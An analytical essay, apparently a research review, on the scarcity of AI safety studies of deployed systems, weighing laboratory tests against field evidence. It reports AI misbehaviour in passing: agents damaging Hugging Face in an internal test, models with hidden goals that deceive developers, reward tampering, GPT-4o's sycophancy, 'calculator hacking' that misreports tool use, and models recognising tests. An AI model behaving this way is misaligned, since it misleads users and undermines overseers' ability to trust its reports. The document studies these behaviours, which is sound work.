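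It is debatable whether this counts as evidence from a deployed system. The agents were in an internal test without the safeguards OpenAI puts around its products, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype the company never meant to release. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. Although the incident is therefore poor evidence about ChatGPT, it did real damage to Hugging Face and is good evidence about how an AI company supervises its most capable models. A coder who accepts incident reports as evidence from use would probably include both documents, while one who requires a product with users would exclude them.

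Strauss and colleagues' method covers OpenAI's website, so it might include a later report of this kind by the company, but it would miss METR's because METR isn't one of their eleven institutions. Beyond these two reports, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

### Which explanations the counts can separate

The figures are good enough to reject some single-cause explanations. Companies' fear of bad publicity can't by itself explain why university researchers write so little about high-risk uses. Closed company records can't explain why so few safety researchers recruit participants, and concern about extinction can't explain why people who design systems for disaster relief seldom test them in the field. Of the proposed causes, only the cost and slowness of real-world studies plausibly apply to all of these groups,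 so they probably explain a good part of the general shortage.

Field studies are slow and expensive in both safety and ethics, so those obstacles don't explain the gap between the two fields. Ethics conferences may be more willing to accept such studies, or ethics researchers may be following their field's early examples. Some of the gap also comes from Silva's definitions, which class much of the work on deployed systems as ethics or reliability. Comparing ethics papers at machine learning conferences with those at ethics conferences would help separate the influence of the conference from that of the field.

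Other causes are harder to tell apart because they have the same effect on published papers. When a company publishes no study of its own users, an outsider can't tell whether lawyers blocked one, the company was worried about competitors, or nobody did one. A researcher might write an interpretability paper out of fear of a catastrophe, a need to publish soon, or both. Abstracts rarely include the reason, so counting more of them wouldn't fill the gap. Interviews with researchers, or a survey about their abandoned projects, would be more likely to reveal the reasons.

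## Judging whether the share is too low

If only 1% of AI safety papers draw on deployed systems, whether that is too few depends on how well laboratory tests predict behavior in use. A handful of field studies might be enough to check tests that predict it well, but would leave important questions unanswered if the tests often miss failures.

### What laboratory work can do

An experiment lets researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), researchers at Vals AI and Stanford simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, and checked the replies against 22 safety criteria. The failure rate was 43.3% without special instructions and 24.9% with standing instructions written for teenagers. In a live product, the company might introduce such instructions in the same week as a new model, and nobody could tell which had helped. It would also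 be unethical to give half of a group of distressed teenagers the less protected chatbot.

Simulation also lets researchers study extreme situations. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes tests of four language models in simulated crises based on documented cases, including suicides and psychotic episodes. Over 157,054 conversation turns, the models performed adequately in moderate scenarios but failed badly in extreme ones.

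The most ambitious argument for laboratory work is that it lets researchers study failures that may not have happened yet. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at Anthropic, points out that there was almost no strong evidence for the failures that worry safety researchers most, such as a model deceiving its developers during training. That would require several abilities at once, so it might not appear in a product until models were capable of serious harm. The researchers therefore proposed building models with one part of the problem at a time, much as biologists study a disease in mice.

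These experiments vary in how realistic they are. Researchers who have to instruct a model to deceive people learn only that it can, but they learn something about how likely deception is if it emerges in ordinary training despite efforts to prevent it. The amount of artificial steering needed gives a rough idea of how far away the danger is.

Building the fault in also lets the researchers test a remedy, because they know what it should remove. Suppose they train many models to behave well during testing and pursue another goal after release. If standard safety training removed the hidden goal every time, that would be evidence that such behaviour is unlikely in practice. The researchers didn't expect the training to work every time, and already had some preliminary evidence that it wouldn't.

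One reader of the post doubted that the more artificial experiments would reveal much about what happens outside the laboratory. That seems right about how often failures occur, but a potentially catastrophic failure may be worth studying before anyone knows how likely it is. That reason applies to only a small part of the literature, however. The conference tracker counted only five papers on model organisms, so most laboratory research needs another justification.

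### From the laboratory to ChatGPT

Researchers observed sycophancy in the laboratory before it caused trouble in a product. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models given a chance to cheat did things ranging from sycophancy to tampering with their own reward.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that pre-release tests had missed the problem. OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style but had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

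Researchers had identified the failure in advance, which supports the case for laboratory work. But their findings didn't show that a routine update would make it much worse, and the warning was of little use when the release tests didn't check for it. OpenAI also couldn't have used a laboratory rate to predict how many users would complain. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that measured sycophancy varies with the task and with how developers trained the model.

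### Failures that build up in use

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that many of the most consequential failures in deployed systems are easy to overlook because the output looks plausible, the fault lies in several components, and the risk builds over weeks or months. The system may also weaken people's ability to catch its mistakes. One of their examples is "calibration debt", in which people come to rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies.

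Suppose, for example, that 20 of every 1,000 answers from a clinic's chatbot contain a serious error. A nurse who checks carefully catches 90% of them, so two reach patients. After months of mostly good answers, the nurse checks less carefully and catches only 30%, so 14 reach patients. A test of the model would show no change, because the chatbot makes errors at the same rate as before.

Their other examples include human reviewers who have too little time or authority to overrule a system, and false information that an assistant stores in memory and later treats as fact. Longer conversations can also reveal failures that a test with one question and one answer would miss. In *SAFE-Teen*, when a simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10–12 percentage points in more than 80% of the chatbots without the special instructions.

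Kasneci and Kasneci say that their paper doesn't estimate how common these failures are in use, and that some of its evidence comes from simulations and other controlled tests. The paper is therefore a good reason to look for such failures, but it can't establish that they cause more harm than the obvious ones. It also shows that laboratory researchers can study users and workflows if they choose to.

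### The same behaviour before and after release

A test result can't show how much harm to expect without information about what people use the system for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that the same failure rate means something different in a rare situation and a common one:

expected failures = conversations × share of conversations of that kind × failure rate

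Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month and fails 1% of the time on each of two subjects. It will fail about 100 times a month on the first subject if that comes up in one conversation in 1,000, and about 10,000 times on the second if that comes up in one in ten.

Even with this correction, the failure rate may differ in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked this at OpenAI by measuring the same behaviour before and after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and replaced its last reply with one from the new model. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about tool use. After the new model's release, they graded its real conversations in the same way. The study used about 1.3 million conversations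 from August 2025 to March 2026.

They compared this method with one of OpenAI's standard tests, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For banned content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The standard test was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour that changed this much, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

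Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's. It predicted that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the test software and the live product rather than from changes in what people asked, so better simulation might reduce them. In a separate experiment on coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had another model imitate the responses of files, programs and online services. A model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original code, past tool responses and other records, this rose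 to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

The study also supports the concern that models can recognise tests. A copy of GPT-5.2 classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

All the researchers worked at OpenAI, and they had data only from ChatGPT users who allowed the company to use their conversations. They excluded business customers and software that uses the model through the API. Grading the replies can't show what users did next. A simulation with a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

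The most useful result for judging the balance of research is probably how much the test improved when it started from real conversations. This is a reason to collect more evidence from real use, but much of that evidence's value may come from improving laboratory tests.

### Self-harm in benchmarks and real chats

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared published tests with real use for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. The two are less directly comparable than in the OpenAI study. The tests mostly measured whether the model gave harmful answers, while the audit of real conversations checked whether people at risk of suicide or self-harm were offered crisis resources. The tests also used the model alone, without the product's separate system for detecting risk.

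In one test, 0.4% of Ash's answers to questions about suicide and self-harm were harmful. The figure rose to 10% when the researchers followed up with "This is for a presentation". Ash and the general-purpose models all scored nearly perfectly on two other tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them.

For the audit, the team sampled 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025. A language model flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm, and Ash's detection system had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three were about self-harm.

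The published failure rate is 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. But many of the 800 involved no real risk, and the detection system had already handled more than half. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the system missed, the rate was 3.8%. Clinicians also read a random sample of 600 conversations and found no failures, but only six involved a risk. With no failures in six cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0% to 39%. The audit shows that failures were rare among all conversations, but it is much weaker evidence of how reliably Ash helps someone who needs it.

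Real conversations also contained things a test designer would be unlikely to invent. One user told the chatbot about a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours showed how urgent the feeling was. The detection system missed later messages in the code, but the chatbot interpreted them using the user's explanation and offered help.

Four of the study's six authors worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and all the users had agreed to share their data for research. An independent audit of several products would be stronger evidence.

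### How far the comparison with medicine goes

Medicine is one model for combining different kinds of evidence. Laboratory studies show how a drug acts on cells or animals. Trials show whether patients who take it do better than similar patients who don't. Monitoring after approval can find rare side effects, as well as problems in people the trials excluded.

A larger laboratory programme can't replace the monitoring. If none of 3,000 people in a trial has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million patients. This estimate uses the "rule of three", which Stamatis and colleagues also used for their random sample. The same calculation applies to a chatbot with millions of users.

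The comparison with drug research is consistent with a small share of papers on deployed systems. Researchers study many compounds that never become medicines, so we would expect more early papers than late ones. But a drug company usually has to provide evidence from trials before selling a new drug. Strauss and colleagues note that the pharmaceutical, car and aviation industries have independent testing and mandatory disclosure, and that AI development has no equivalent. A low share of later-stage research is more worrying when products can reach the public without it.

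AI systems are harder to monitor than drugs in some ways. A company can change a chatbot's model or instructions at any time, whereas a pill's composition stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than between one model and the next, although changes to the instructions and other adjustments make this hard to interpret. People also use a general chatbot for almost anything, while regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse of the most advanced models as immature. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a drug can't do.

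AI researchers can repeat the same conversation with two models and compare the results, while a doctor can't give the same patient two drugs at the same moment and compare their effects. This makes some questions about real use easier to study in AI than in medicine, if researchers can get the conversations.

### Why counts can't set the right proportion

Counts of harmful incidents, like counts of papers, are an imperfect guide to how much research should study deployed systems. If most reported harm came from ordinary use, that might be a reason for most research to study it. But people report only the failures they notice and think worth reporting, and Strauss and colleagues call the existing incident databases "piecemeal".

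Suppose coding assistants delete files 1,000 times, and medical chatbots give subtly wrong advice 10,000 times. Everyone notices the deletions and 10% report them, producing 100 reports. Only 1% of the patients notice the bad advice and 10% of those report it, producing ten. A database of these reports would contain ten times as many deletions as cases of bad advice, although bad advice was ten times as common. It would contain nothing about unreleased models. Incident reports are still useful for discovering new kinds of failure, as the study of coding assistants by Al Hasan and Biswas showed.

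A different problem with paper counts is that they treat all papers equally, even though some cost far more than others. Silva found about 17 safety papers with evidence from deployed systems, or 0.8% of the total. If each had cost 20 times as much as each of the other papers, they would account for about 14% of the spending.

Papers also differ in influence. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who develop safety benchmarks. These developers hoped that others would use their benchmarks to measure progress and compare companies, but had little feedback on whether anyone did. Participants in industry said they relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback for their own decisions, rather than on published benchmarks. Interviews like these can't show how common this practice is, but a hundred benchmark papers could have less effect on products than one good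 analysis of user logs.

A better question is how valuable the next study would be, which depends on how likely it is to change a decision, how much better the new decision would be, and what the study would cost. If a hospital is deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot that already does well on medical exams, another exam probably won't change its decision, but a small trial with patients might. If a company is worried that its next model could hide its aims, a survey of current users would help little, and a laboratory experiment would be better.

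The more often researchers have asked a question, the less another similar study is likely to add. Red-teaming is already one of the largest safety topics, so another study of a deployed system may well be more informative than another jailbreak study. But an area can also have few studies because good ones are difficult, and then extra money might produce only weak ones.

More comparisons like OpenAI's would help settle the matter, especially if independent researchers ran them on several companies' products. Extra field studies would add little where laboratory tests predict real behaviour well, but much more where the predictions are wrong by a factor of 20. At present, the case for more deployment research seems strongest for products that millions of people already use, and weakest for dangers that depend on abilities models don't yet have.

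### Remedies and their adoption

The main proposals would give researchers better data, protect them legally, require companies to report incidents, and make field studies easier to publish.

Better access to data would probably help most, because it would improve both field studies and laboratory tests. Strauss and colleagues argue that their plan for tiered access is becoming technically feasible because developers already use standard tools to record what their AI systems do. Privacy is a harder problem. Stamatis and colleagues, for example, could not publish the conversations used in their audit.

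Public data can fill part of the gap. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. The simulation was right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. Its estimates of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. A newer public collection might do better, and would cost far less than a system of supervised access.

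Adoption so far has mostly involved summaries and documents. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the signatories of the Delhi Declaration of February 2026 committed to publishing aggregated information about AI use. That information could show how many people ask chatbots about their health, but not what bad advice they received. Under its April 2026 safety policy, Anthropic promises to publish risk reports and gives outside reviewers private versions. This is a form of tiered access, but to reports rather than users' conversations. Access to raw records can still depend on an invitation, as it did for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

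Strauss and colleagues proposed legal safe harbours for companies and researchers. These wouldn't oblige anyone to share anything, so they would work best alongside a duty to provide access. A badly drafted law could also shield a company from responsibility for the harm itself. The recent policies that Vishwarupe and colleagues review have begun to require transparency, which is different from protecting people who share or examine the data.

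Legislation has gone further on incident reporting. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of very large models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law gives researchers a general right to read the reports. Kasneci and Kasneci also want organisations to record near misses, such as a wrong drug dose that a nurse corrects in time. This would reveal some failures that never become incidents, but estimating how often such failures happen would also require records of how much people use the system.

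Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for conference papers that claim an advanced model is safe. Researchers would normally publish their materials. If that were too dangerous or would violate privacy, a confidential panel could inspect them instead. If that were also impossible, the paper could mention the claim but not use it to justify a release. The middle level could help a company publish research based on private conversations. The scheme was still a proposal in 2026, and it would not by itself persuade reviewers to value slow field studies.

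NeurIPS added a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and one for position papers in 2025, where Dolin and colleagues argued for statistically sound monitoring of medical AI after release. A track for field studies would be a natural next step, especially if it accepted research on models that had since been replaced. Medical journals and software engineering conferences already publish such studies, so safety researchers can submit their work there, even if those publications count for less when they apply for machine learning jobs.
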